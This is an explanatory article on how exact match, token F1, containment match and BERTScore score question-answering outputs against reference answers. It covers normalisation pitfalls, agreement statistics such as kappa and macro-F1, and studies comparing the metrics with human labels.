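# Exact match and BERTScore in question answering, and what it means when they disagree

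## Scoring an answer against a reference

A question answering dataset pairs each question with one or more reference answers, which it lists as correct. A metric compares a system's answer with a reference answer and returns a number. When a question has several reference answers, researchers usually compare the system's answer with each one and keep the highest number. Papers and leaderboards report the average over the dataset.

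Exact match and BERTScore both score an answer by comparing it with a reference answer. Exact match returns 1 if the two are identical, ignoring details such as capitals and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. BERTScore returns a continuous score that is high when the words of the two texts have similar representations inside a language model. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) proposed BERTScore for scoring machine translations and image captions, and other researchers later applied it to question answering. Often, one metric gives an answer a high score and the other gives it a low one.

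For the question "Which school did the surgeon graduate from?", the reference answer is "Harvard Medical School". One system answers "School of Medicine at Harvard" and another answers "Harvard Law School". Each answer shares exactly two words with the reference, "Harvard" and "School", and neither matches it exactly. Only the first is correct, because "Medicine" means the same as "Medical" here and "Law" does not.

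### Kinds of answer

The difficulty of scoring an answer depends first on how much freedom the system has in wording it. Systems have the least freedom in extractive question answering, where the answer must be a span, a stretch of text copied from a given passage. The best-known extractive dataset is SQuAD (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which has 107,785 question-answer pairs. Paid crowdworkers wrote questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and highlighted the smallest segment that answered each one. Other workers gave at least two further answers to each development and test question. Spans are easier to evaluate than free text because a correct system will often pick the same characters as a person. But people do not always highlight the same words, and human answers in SQuAD scored 86.8% against one another by word overlap.

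For short open answers, the system is given no passage and has to produce a name, a date or a number, in any form, from what it has learned or can look up. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) presented in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, limits this variety by restricting how questions are worded. Question writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, since both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be right. They had to ask "which city" or "which company".

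Chat models answer in free-form sentences, so a correct answer may not match the reference exactly. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) asked several systems where the greasers live in S. E. Hinton's novel *The Outsiders*. The reference answer is "Tulsa, Oklahoma". A system trained on question-answering data returned exactly that string. Microsoft's Bing Chat wrote that the story takes place in Tulsa in the 1960s and that the greasers live on the poorer East Side of town. Human annotators accepted both answers.

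Asking a chat model to be tidy does not remove the problem. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, told 36 models to end every reply with "Final answer:" and the answer itself. On passage questions Google's Gemma-3 models kept to this format almost without fail. A word-overlap check on the extracted answers still put their accuracy 12 to 31 points too low, often because the models wrote a long answer after the prescribed words. (The yardstick was a large language model's verdicts, which agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time.)

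Copying an answer from the source doesn't guarantee a stable score either. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (Ye, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that, for questions about images, the choice of evaluator affects scores far more when the answer is copied from text in the image than when it is a single value. A number has few plausible spellings, but a copied phrase can start or stop one word too early.

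### What the score stands in for

A metric's score is a substitute for a human label, which is a person's judgement that an answer is correct or incorrect. Researchers use metrics because human labelling is slow and expensive, but they seldom check how well the scores agree with human judgement. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation, a field that needs many correctness labels. Of these, 61 used an automatic method to judge correctness, and only 14 of the 61 validated the method against human judgement.

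Human annotators also judge answers relative to a reference. In the *Outsiders* example, the reference gave the city, so the annotators marked an answer that named only the East Side as incorrect, although the accepted Bing Chat answer contained the same fact. References can also be wrong. Wei and colleagues estimate an error rate of about 3% for SimpleQA, partly because reputable sources contradict each other, for instance on the date when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. Wang and colleagues kept some factually wrong references in their data and still labelled answers against them.

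Whether an answer is equivalent to the reference also depends on the question, which neither metric takes as input in its standard form. Two strings can be equivalent answers to one question and not to another. "Harvard" answers "Which university did the surgeon attend?" but not "Which school of the university?". Yona (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, points out that "August 4, 1961" and "1961" both correctly answer the question of when Barack Obama was born. The year alone would not be enough if the question asked for the day. Wei and colleagues included this dependence in the instructions for their automatic grader. If the question asks which city OpenAI has its headquarters in and the reference is "San Francisco, California", the grader should accept "San Francisco", because the question doesn't ask for the state.

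Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, turned these intuitions into a definition of answer equivalence. Given the question and its context, an answer can stand in place of the reference if it meets two conditions:

- It contains at least the relevant information that the reference contains.
- It adds nothing misleading and no excessive superfluous information.

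Whether an answer is acceptable can depend on which of two texts is the reference. One SQuAD question asks what characteristic, other than many sunny days, is typical of the weather in Southern California. The reference is "infrequent rain", and the answer "rain" fails because it omits the word that matters. If "rain" were the reference, the answer "infrequent rain" would pass because it includes everything in the reference and adds a relevant detail. A more specific answer may therefore be acceptable where a vaguer one is not. Exact match cannot capture this difference because string equality is symmetric, and the usual form of BERTScore also gives the same value when the two texts are swapped.

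Other researchers use different rules for what counts as correct. Risch, Möller and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models*, sorted pairs of answers into three classes, and put "Joseph Priestley" and "Priestley" in the middle one, for answers of similar meaning where one is less detailed. Under the rules of Wei and colleagues, "Michelle" is correct when the question asks for the name of Obama's wife. The grading scheme in *SanSi* (2026) accepts extra words that only add detail, but it grades a broader or narrower answer as partial, which does not count as right. *SAGE-QA* (2026) uses a graded scale and puts meaningful omissions and meaningful additions in the same band, from 0.80 to 0.94. The rules also differ on hedged answers. A reply that lists several candidates without settling on one was incorrect under the original SimpleQA instructions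 but counts as "not attempted" in the revised benchmark, *SimpleQA Verified* (2025). So a claim that a metric is, say, 80% accurate holds only for the labelling rules used to measure it.

### Tokens, embeddings and cosine similarity

A person labels an answer by reading it, but a metric needs a mechanical way to compare two texts. Exact match compares their characters, while BERTScore compares their embeddings, which need some explanation.

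BERT, the language model BERTScore is named after, first cuts text into tokens. A token is a word in BERT's vocabulary or, if the word is missing from the vocabulary, a piece of it. The model then turns each token into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. It learns to produce these numbers by training to guess words blanked out of ordinary sentences. Words that fit the same gaps tend to end up with arrows that point in similar directions.

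BERT's embeddings are contextual, meaning they depend on the surrounding words. "School" has one embedding in "Harvard Medical School" and another in "a school of fish". Older methods gave each word a single embedding for all its uses.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows agree in direction. For embeddings u and v, the formula is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and ‖u‖ and ‖v‖ are the lengths of the arrows. The value is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. With only two dimensions, the arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, the sum of products is 12 + 12 = 24, and the cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. BERTScore performs this calculation for every pairing of a token in the answer with a token in the reference, and builds its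 value from the best matches.

### How researchers test a metric

Since a metric stands in for human labels, the natural test is to collect labels for a sample of answers and see how often the metric reproduces them. A continuous score like BERTScore first needs a threshold, a cut-off above which the score counts as "correct". Every answer then falls into one of four cells. Suppose that people label 90 of 100 answers correct, and that the metric's verdicts come out as follows (the counts are invented):

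| | Metric accepts | Metric rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Human label: correct** | 84 true positives | 6 false negatives |
| **Human label: incorrect** | 4 false positives | 6 true negatives |

The metric's accuracy is the share of answers on which it agrees with the label, here 84 + 6 out of 100, or 90%. A metric that accepted all 100 answers would also reach 90%, so researchers report figures that cannot be inflated by accepting every answer.

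Cohen's kappa, written κ, asks how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each assigned verdicts at random but kept their own share of "correct" ones. In the table, 90% of the human labels and 88% of the metric's verdicts are "correct", so chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.804. Observed agreement is 0.90, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or about 0.49. Kappa is 0 for the metric that accepts everything.

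When nearly all answers are correct, the person and the metric both give the verdict "correct" nearly every time, so chance agreement is close to 1. That leaves little room between chance and perfect agreement, so a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) give the example of two veterinarians who examined the eyes of 60 dogs. The two agreed on 53 left eyes, and both said "yes" for 52 of those, but kappa was 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the data so that the 53 agreements split almost evenly between "yes" and "no", kappa rose to 0.77.

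Macro-F1 handles imbalance differently. For the class "correct", precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct (84 of 88) and recall is the share of correct answers that the metric accepts (84 of 90). F1 is their harmonic mean, 0.94. The same calculation for the class "incorrect" gives only 0.55, because half of the metric's rejections are mistakes. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, 0.74, so the ten incorrect answers count as much as the ninety correct ones. The metric that accepts everything gets 0.47.

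Badshah and Sajjad (2025), in *DAFE*, turned to macro-F1 because their kappa values looked misleadingly low on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions that most of their systems answered correctly. This only partly solved the problem. For one language model judging one system's answers, kappa was 0.89 on another dataset, AmbigQA, and 0.55 on TriviaQA, while macro-F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.77. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, explain that macro-F1 is calculated partly from precision, which depends on how common each class is. They recommend the average of the two recalls, which is 0.77 for the table above (0.93 for correct answers and 0.60 for incorrect ones). Neither recall changes merely because a dataset contains more correct answers, so their average is safer for comparing results across datasets.

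All these figures require a threshold, and a poor threshold can make a useful score look bad. Rank correlation doesn't need one. Spearman's rho measures how well the order of the answers by metric score matches their order by human rating, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Kendall's tau compares the number of answer pairs that both rankings put in the same order with the number that they put in opposite orders. Bulian and colleagues report both accuracy and Spearman's rho for token F1, a score based on shared words. Token F1 agreed with the human labels on 76% of test pairs with a threshold of 0.5, and on 83% with a threshold that they had tuned on other data. Rho was 0.69 in both cases, because changing the threshold doesn't change the order of the scores.

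Agreement between human annotators limits how well any metric can match their labels. Wang and colleagues measured a kappa of at least 0.86 between their annotators on every part of their data. Ilia and Aziz found 0.88 on TriviaQA but 0.75 on deliberately ambiguous questions.

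## How exact match is computed and which correct answers it rejects

To compute exact match, a short program cleans up two strings, a step called normalisation, and checks whether they are then the same. This requires no threshold or language model. Many of the metric's odd results come from what normalisation deletes or leaves unchanged.

### The SQuAD procedure

Researchers who report exact match often use the scoring script that came with SQuAD, which anyone can read in Hugging Face's *compute score*, a page on a site for sharing models and code. The script applies four steps to the system's answer and to each reference answer:

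1. Change all letters to lower case.
2. Delete every punctuation mark, leaving no space behind.
3. Replace the words "a", "an" and "the" with a space.
4. Reduce every run of spaces to one and trim both ends.

If n(x) is the string that these steps make from x, the score is

EM = 1 if n(answer) = n(reference), otherwise 0

The script keeps the highest score over a question's references, and a question that the system left unanswered counts as 0 in the average.

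In the running example, normalisation turns the reference into "harvard medical school", the correct answer into "school of medicine at harvard" and the wrong answer into "harvard law school". Neither answer equals the reference, so both score 0. "The Harvard Medical School." would score 1, because normalisation removes the article and the full stop and converts the capitals to lower case.

The script removes punctuation before articles, so "U.S.A." becomes "usa" and matches "USA". If it removed articles first, it would delete the "A" between the last two full stops, and "U.S.A." would no longer match "USA". But removing punctuation also causes mismatches. Bulian and colleagues give the example of a question asking whose army liberated Warsaw in 1806, with the reference answer "Napoleon's". Removing the apostrophe turns the reference into "napoleons", so the answer "Napoleon" scores 0.

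The script is also written for English text. It removes only English articles and the punctuation marks on a standard American keyboard, so curly apostrophes, long dashes and Chinese full stops stay in the answer.

Not everyone normalises answers in the same way. *Beyond Compressing Everything* (2026) adds a step that maps true/false labels to "yes" and "no". *Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content* (2025) keeps articles and strips punctuation only from the ends of a string, so "U.S." becomes "u.s" and does not match "US". Two papers can therefore report different scores for identical answers.

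### Token F1 and containment match

Two looser metrics use the same normalisation. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Its tokens are simply the words between spaces, unlike the word pieces that BERT uses. Precision is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall is the same number divided by the number of words in the reference. Their harmonic mean simplifies to

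token F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in answer + words in reference)

A repeated word counts as shared only as often as it occurs in both texts.

"School of Medicine at Harvard" has five words and shares two with the three-word reference, "Harvard Medical School", so its token F1 is 4/8, or 0.50. "Harvard Law School" has three words and also shares two, so this wrong answer scores higher, at 4/6, or 0.67. The correct answer loses points for the extra words "of" and "at", and "medicine" earns no more credit than "law" because neither is the same word as "medical".

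Bulian and colleagues found the same reversal in SQuAD. One question asks about the believed relationship between two classes of computational problem, and the reference is "NP is not equal to co-NP". The answer "P is not equal to NP" is a different claim, but it scores above 0.8. Another question asks which types of teachers are retiring the most. "Secondary school" is correct, since the question already mentions teachers, but it scores 0.8 against the reference "secondary school teachers". Any threshold that accepts this correct answer also accepts the wrong answer to the first question.

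Token F1 also ignores word order, so "from Paris to London" scores 1 against "from London to Paris". A score of 0.6 does not mean an answer is twice as correct as one that scores 0.3, and Bulian and colleagues found a sizeable share of answers equivalent to the reference in every score range above 0.

Containment match returns 1 or 0, like exact match, but accepts any answer that contains a reference as a substring. Wang and colleagues used exact match for their trained question answering system and containment match for the chat models, whose long answers would almost never equal a reference. If the reference is "Harvard Medical School", the answer "The surgeon graduated from Harvard Medical School" scores 1 under containment match. Its token F1 is 0.67, the same as that of the wrong answer "Harvard Law School". "School of Medicine at Harvard" still scores 0 under containment match because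 it doesn't contain the reference word for word.

The looser rule also accepts wrong answers. "She applied to Harvard Medical School but graduated from Yale" contains the reference and scores 1. Wang and colleagues found real cases in which an answer negated the reference or used it only as part of a statement with a different meaning. Short references can also match inside unrelated words or numbers, as "no" does in "I don't know" and "12" does in "1912". Comparing whole words prevents these matches but does not detect negation. *Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content* looks for the reference only in the first 50 tokens of a response, which leaves less room for an accidental match but gives a score of 0 to a correct answer that comes later.

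### From answer patterns to SQuAD

Matching answer strings was a problem before SQuAD. In 1999 the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation series run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, added a question answering track. Systems returned up to five short snippets for each question, along with their source documents, and human assessors judged every snippet. Researchers then wanted to reuse the questions to test new systems without hiring assessors again.

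According to TREC's *Question Answering Collections* page, reusing assessors' judgments is much harder for answers than for documents. A document has an identifier, so a program can easily check whether an assessor has already judged it. For answers, assessors judge the string itself, and two systems seldom return the same string.

Voorhees and Tice (2000), in *Building a Question Answering Test Collection*, described a workaround called answer patterns. Each pattern is a regular expression, a template that can match many strings. For the Harvard question, a pattern that matches either "Medical" or "Medicine" would accept "School of Medicine at Harvard" and reject "Harvard Law School", but it would also accept the wrong answer "Yale School of Medicine". Someone has to write each pattern by hand and foresee which correct answers it might reject and which wrong ones it might accept.

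Voorhees and Tice doubted that any such method could be fully reliable, writing that a program can hardly tell whether the difference between a new string and a judged one affects correctness (quoted in Bulian and colleagues). TREC still calls patterns "a partial solution". Token F1 also dates from the track's first year, when Breck and colleagues (1999) used it to evaluate their system, Qanda.

SQuAD replaced the hand-written pattern with a list of plain strings, the spans that several people had highlighted. To estimate human performance, Rajpurkar and colleagues scored the second human answer to each test question against the others. Exact match was 77.0%, almost ten points below token F1. Most mismatches occurred because one person included a phrase that another left out, as in "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough".

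Researchers then applied the metric to open-domain questions, which come without a passage. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) traces the standard way of scoring such questions back to SQuAD. Without a passage, a system can answer in words that the annotators never saw. *Quasar* (2017), an early dataset that adopted the SQuAD metrics for free-form answers, already describes them as "far from perfect". Its human testers lost credit for typing "0" where the reference was "zero".

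### The correct answers that exact match rejects

Every answer in the following table is correct but scores 0 by exact match. The examples come from Wang and colleagues, Bulian and colleagues, *Quasar*, and Kamalloo and colleagues. The last two columns give the results of the looser metrics, computed with the SQuAD normalisation.

| Type of mismatch | Reference | Rejected answer | Token F1 | Containment match |
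|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym or other name | Lionel Messi | Leo Messi | 0.50 | 0 |
| Different order | 8 September 2010 | Amnesia: The Dark Descent was released on September 8, 2010. | 0.50 | 0 |
| More detail | HIV/AIDS | HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication | 0.29 | 1 |
| Less detail | secondary school teachers | secondary school | 0.80 | 0 |
| Number format | zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
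| Different unit | 50–140 cm | 0.5–1.4 m | 0 | 0 |
| Not in the reference list | Peking | Jicheng | 0 | 0 |
| Full sentence | 1995 | Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995. | 0.25 | 1 |

Containment match accepts only the two answers that repeat the reference word for word. Neither looser metric helps with numbers, units or the former names of Beijing. A program can convert some numbers and dates to a common form before comparing them, but each conversion needs its own rule. Some equivalences would not appear in any general list of synonyms. When a SQuAD question asked who Nikola Tesla thought would run the world of the future, the reference was "women" and a system answered "Queen Bees". That answer is acceptable only because the passage uses the phrase as a metaphor for women.

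Kamalloo and colleagues counted how often each type occurs among 493 answers that people had accepted and exact match had rejected. Of these, 50.3% meant the same as the reference but used different words. This group includes full sentences that contain the reference (10.1% of all the rejections), different forms of the same name (9.3%) and small additions or omissions such as "ordinary citizens" for "citizens" (11.4%).

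Another 15.0% gave a time or place at a different level of detail. For example, "Camping World Stadium" and "Orlando, Florida" are both correct answers to where the Citrus Bowl, an American football game, takes place this year.

The remaining third or so of the rejections had less to do with wording. List-style questions accounted for 20.6%, because they often have more correct answers than the references include. One asks for an example of a government monopoly in the United States, and its references omitted the United States Postal Service. Another 14% came from ambiguous questions and incorrect references. For example, the correct answer to when the next episode of the television series *iZombie* airs changes each week.

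Exact match rejects correct answers often enough that a score of 0 is weak evidence that an answer is wrong. Bulian and colleagues asked people to judge pairs of SQuAD answers and references that did not match exactly, and the raters called 55% of the pairs equivalent. The share was lower for a weaker system because more of its mismatches were real mistakes.

### How the length of the reference list matters

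Since the script keeps the highest score over the references, adding a reference can raise a score but never lower it. If "School of Medicine at Harvard" were added to the references for the running example, that answer would score 1, but "Harvard's medical school" would still score 0.

Bulian and colleagues measured how the number of reference answers affects token F1 on SQuAD. They scored three systems against one reference per question and against all the available references, three on average and at most six. Each system gained about 7.5 points from the additional references. The strongest, Luke, rose from 87.3 to 95.0, while its accuracy according to human labels was 96.8%. So most of Luke's apparent errors with one reference came from having too few references. Even with all the references, Luke's exact match score was 89.8%, lower than its F1.

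Longer lists of reference answers cost more money, and each new reference adds less than the one before it. Si and colleagues (2021) tried a cheaper method, adding other names for people and places from Freebase, a large database of facts. Kamalloo and colleagues point out that this helps only when the database contains the answer, and it rarely contains numbers or ordinary phrases.

Exact match would reject no correct answers if the reference list were complete. Kamalloo and colleagues computed their human scores this way, by adding every answer their annotators had accepted to the references and running the comparison again. But their longer list is complete only for the systems they tested. A new system will word some of its answers differently, and the TREC organisers had the same problem when they tried to reuse their judgements.

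### The wrong answers that exact match accepts

Exact match seldom produces false positives, because a wrong answer would have to be the same string as a reference. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google search queries, people agreed with 99.6% of the answers that exact match accepted from the trained system Wang and colleagues tested.

Exact match can accept an answer that is correct only by coincidence. Suppose a question asks when a town rebuilt its bridge, and the reference is "1944". A system takes "1944" from a sentence about the town's liberation, which happened in the same year. A person who saw only the string would accept it too, but the system has not found the fact that the question asks for. In a related case, from the second year of the question answering track, TREC's assessors marked an answer as "unsupported" if the string was correct but the document that the system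 cited did not show it. Neither answer patterns nor exact match can detect unsupported answers.

Normalisation causes other false positives by deleting differences that matter. "Vitamin A" becomes "vitamin" because the script treats the letter as an article, so the incomplete answer "vitamin" scores 1. "1.5 million" and "15 million" both become "15 million", and the language names "C++" and "C#" both become "c". These errors matter little on a dataset of names and places, but a researcher should check for them before using the script on measurements or program code.

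When the reference answer is wrong, exact match accepts that wrong answer and rejects the correct one. In the data that Kamalloo and colleagues checked, the reference for the largest ethnic group in Mexico was "K'iche", so a system that answers "K'iche" scores 1 and one that correctly answers "Mestizos" scores 0.

### How far exact match underrated language models

Exact match rejects correct answers far more often than it accepts wrong ones, so it usually understates accuracy. Kamalloo and colleagues measured the gap for the systems of 2023. They drew 301 questions at random from the 3,610 test questions of NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions without passages, and collected answers from 12 systems. Ten of the systems looked up passages before answering. The other two were OpenAI's InstructGPT answering from memory, prompted with only the question in one setting and with 64 example questions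 and answers as well in the other.

The systems gave 1,490 different answers. Two of the paper's authors judged each one, using a search engine. They saw only the question and the answer, not which system had written it or whether it was a reference. They disagreed on 202 answers, and a third annotator decided those. The table gives the resulting accuracy, in per cent, for four of the systems. DPR and EMDR² are among the systems that looked up passages.

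| System | Exact match | Token F1 | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, question only | 12.6 | 27.5 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, with 64 examples | 33.9 | 50.5 | 75.8 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.3 | 58.8 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 62.6 | 73.1 |

Accuracy was 24 points higher on average with human labels than with exact match, and the ranking of systems changed. EMDR² was the best system by exact match, but InstructGPT with examples was the best by human labels. InstructGPT without examples rose from last place to joint fourth. Kendall's tau with the human ranking was only 0.23 for exact match and 0.37 for token F1. Adding examples to InstructGPT's prompt raised its accuracy by 21 points by exact match but only 4 by human labels, probably because the examples mainly taught the model to answer briefly.

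The annotators judged whether each answer was true, without comparing it with the reference, so the 24-point gap includes wrong references and questions with many right answers as well as differences in wording. The gap would be smaller if an answer had to be equivalent to the reference to count as correct.

Kamalloo and colleagues also tested answer patterns on 444 questions from the 2002 TREC track. Accuracy measured with patterns was still 9.9 points lower on average than accuracy measured with human labels, but both methods ranked the systems in the same order, except for the two versions of InstructGPT. The best system of 2002, a heavily engineered program without a modern neural network, scored 88.1% with the patterns, higher than any of the newer systems. InstructGPT ranked ahead of it only with human labels.

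Models newer than InstructGPT run into the same problem. *VākQA* (Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues, 2026) tested the metrics in Telugu, a language of southern India, using a sample of 100 from 2,001 short factual questions collected from YouTube quiz videos. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and three sizes of its open model Gemma 3 answered the sample, and five native speakers rated each of the 400 answers from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (fully correct). The raters agreed well after the researchers dropped 20 items whose ratings ranged from 1 to 5.

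Spearman's rho with the average human rating was 0.37 for exact match, 0.49 for token F1, and 0.86 for Gemini as an LLM judge, a language model that sees the question, the reference and the answer. Exact match's lower correlation is partly unavoidable, because a metric with only two values cannot reproduce a ranking on a finer scale. Token F1 can take many values but was still far behind Gemini. Gemini's figure may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers had revised the judge's prompt to bring its ratings as close as possible to the human ones.

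Exact match rejects the same types of correct answers in Telugu as in English. One question asks which regions of India cyclones often hit. The reference is "the East coastal regions", and a system named four states on that coast. The two share no words, so both exact match and token F1 are 0. Another question asks for the date of World Meteorological Day. The reference is "March twenty-three", and the system answered "March 23". The middle-sized Gemma 3, one of the weaker LLM judges, gave this answer the lowest rating, so a language model can make the same kind of mistake.

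String comparison works better when most answers are names. A high proportion of the answers in *CUS-QA* (2025), a set of questions about local knowledge, are named entities. Several string-overlap metrics had correlations above 0.85 with human judgement when scores were averaged for each system. This result supports using string overlap to compare systems more than using exact match to judge a single answer, because these metrics give partial credit and an average can hide many errors on single answers.

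### The case for exact match

Researchers still use exact match in late 2026, often alongside an LLM judge. *Beyond Compressing Everything* reports both and says it added the judge because exact match is strict. *Revisiting NLI* (2025) calls exact match and token F1 inadequate for evaluating current language models. It also objects to LLM judges because many researchers cannot afford them and they make results harder to reproduce.

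The main arguments for exact match are that it takes little compute and is reproducible. The SQuAD script is a few dozen lines long, runs on any computer and always returns the same score for the same strings. An LLM judge's verdict may change when the prompt or model changes. Anyone can also check an exact match result by reading two strings, and a person who disagrees with it can point to the reference or normalisation step responsible.

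Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, and the argument from consistency is strongest where the set of possible answers is closed. In one half of *Quasar*, every answer must come from a fixed vocabulary, so comparing strings is straightforward. The problem with "0" and "zero" arose in the other half, where testers could type anything. Multiple-choice letters, yes/no answers and database identifiers are also closed sets, provided the system returns only the answer.

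*ReCoQA* (2026) tests four language models on a benchmark of real estate questions that require precise figures from several sources, and scores them with both exact match and an LLM judge. The two accuracies never differed by more than about 0.3 percentage points. However, the judge rejected correct lists because the items were in reverse order, and it accepted answers that listed items when the question asked how many there were. These errors partly cancel in an average, so the similar accuracies do not mean that the judge and exact match agreed on every answer. The paper concludes that exact match was the more reliable of the two for its data.

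## How BERTScore is computed

Like token F1, BERTScore is the harmonic mean of a precision and a recall. Token F1 counts only identical words, while BERTScore also gives partial credit to words with similar embeddings.

### The algorithm

An encoder is a language model, such as BERT, that reads a whole text at once and returns an embedding for every token. With an encoder in hand, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues has seven steps:

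1. Split the reference and the answer into tokens with the encoder's own tokeniser.
2. Run the two texts through the encoder separately.
3. Take each token's embedding from one chosen layer of the encoder.
4. Scale every embedding to length 1.
5. Calculate the cosine similarity of every reference token with every answer token.
6. Match each token to the most similar token in the other text.
7. Average the similarities of these matches over the reference tokens to get recall, and over the answer tokens to get precision. Then combine the two into F1.

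The layers in step 3 are the stages in which an encoder builds its embeddings. Each layer adds more information from the surrounding tokens to the embeddings from the previous layer. The basic version of BERT has 12 layers, so it produces 12 embeddings for "School" in the same sentence, and computing BERTScore requires choosing one.

Step 4 makes the cosine easier to calculate, because the sum of products no longer needs dividing by the lengths.

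If r₁ to rₘ are the scaled embeddings of the m reference tokens, and a₁ to aₙ those of the n answer tokens, the formulas are

recall = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ (rᵢ · aⱼ)

precision = (1/n) × Σⱼ maxᵢ (rᵢ · aⱼ)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where maxⱼ picks the largest value over all answer tokens and maxᵢ the largest over all reference tokens. With several references, the code keeps the highest result, as the SQuAD script does.

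Zhang and colleagues call the matching in step 6 greedy because each token is paired with its best match regardless of how the other tokens are paired, so several answer tokens can match the same reference token. They also tried Word Mover's Distance, which looks for the best alignment of the two texts as a whole, but it did not agree with human judgements more consistently. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (Chen, Belouadi and Eger, 2022) found that BERTScore and two later metrics with more elaborate alignments performed very similarly on translations when all three used the same BERT model.

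The formulas do not depend on word order, so any sensitivity to order must come from the embeddings, which depend on each token's position and neighbours. The algorithm also has no normalisation step like the one in the SQuAD script. Capitals can affect the score only if the encoder keeps them, and some BERT models convert all text to lower case.

BERTScore needs far more computation than comparing two strings, but it is still fast. On a single consumer graphics card, Zhang and colleagues scored 2,998 translations in 15.6 seconds. A common implementation of BLEU, a translation metric that counts shared word sequences, took 5.4 seconds.

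### A worked example

The reference is again "Harvard Medical School", and the correct answer is "School of Medicine at Harvard". The similarities in this table are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Reference token | School | of | Medicine | at | Harvard | Highest in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Medical | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
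| School | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| **Highest in column** | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.92 | |

Recall is the average of the last column, (0.92 + 0.85 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.89. Precision is the average of the last row, (0.90 + 0.55 + 0.85 + 0.55 + 0.92) / 5 = 0.754. Their harmonic mean, F1, is 0.816.

The three tokens of the wrong answer, "Harvard Law School", line up with those of the reference, "Harvard Medical School". Suppose that "Harvard" and "School" match their counterparts with a similarity of 0.95 and that "Law" matches "Medical" at 0.75. Precision, recall and F1 are then all (0.95 + 0.75 + 0.95) / 3 = 0.883.

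The wrong answer scores higher, as it did with token F1. Unlike token F1, BERTScore gives "Medicine" more credit than "Law" (0.85 against 0.75), but "of" and "at" have no close counterpart in the reference and lower the correct answer's precision. On recall alone, the correct answer would score slightly higher, 0.89 against 0.883.

### Weighting rare tokens

Tokens like "of" and "at" carry little information, so Zhang and colleagues offer an optional weighting by inverse document frequency (idf), which gives rare tokens more influence than common ones. For a dataset with M references, the weight of a token w is

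idf(w) = −log(number of references that contain w / M)

A token that appears in every reference gets a weight of 0. To avoid taking the logarithm of 0 for a token that appears in none, the code adds 1 to both counts. Weighted recall is then

recall = Σᵢ idf(rᵢ) × maxⱼ (rᵢ · aⱼ) / Σᵢ idf(rᵢ)

and weighted precision has the same form, with a sum over the answer tokens.

Suppose the dataset has 999 references, "of" and "at" each appear in 99 of them, and every other token in the example appears in 9. The weights are then log 10 for "of" and "at" and log 100 for the rest, which is twice as much. The correct answer's precision rises from 0.754 to 0.805 and its F1 from 0.816 to 0.845. The wrong answer's score stays at 0.883 because its three tokens all have the same weight, so it still scores higher than the correct answer.

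The idf weights come from the references alone. This suits translation, where references are full sentences and words like "from" appear in many of them. In question answering, most references are names, dates and short phrases. If a chat model answers "The surgeon graduated from Harvard Medical School", the words "surgeon" and "graduated" may appear in no reference, so they get the highest possible weight. Idf weighting can therefore penalise a full sentence more than plain averaging does.

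In tests by Zhang and colleagues, idf weighting helped with image captions but made no consistent difference to translations. They leave it off by default in their software and warn that the weights become unreliable with few references. Chen and colleagues found that BERTScore's agreement with human judgements on English translations hardly changed when they computed the weights from other collections of text.

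### Rescaling

In practice, BERTScores fall in a narrow band near the top of the range from −1 to 1. *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a note by three of the metric's designers, reports that scores from RoBERTa-large, an improved BERT model, often lie between 0.85 and 0.95. Even unrelated texts can score high. In Hugging Face's *Metric Card for BERT Score*, "hello world" scores 0.74 against "goodnight moon" with a small encoder. Users had complained that good and bad examples got almost the same score, according to release notes reproduced on PyUp, a site that monitors software packages.

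Zhang and colleagues responded with baseline rescaling, a linear adjustment:

rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

The baseline b is the average BERTScore of unrelated sentences, estimated by randomly pairing sentences from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. The number of pairs is one million in the paper and half a million in the note. Each encoder, layer and language needs its own baseline, and so do precision, recall and F1.

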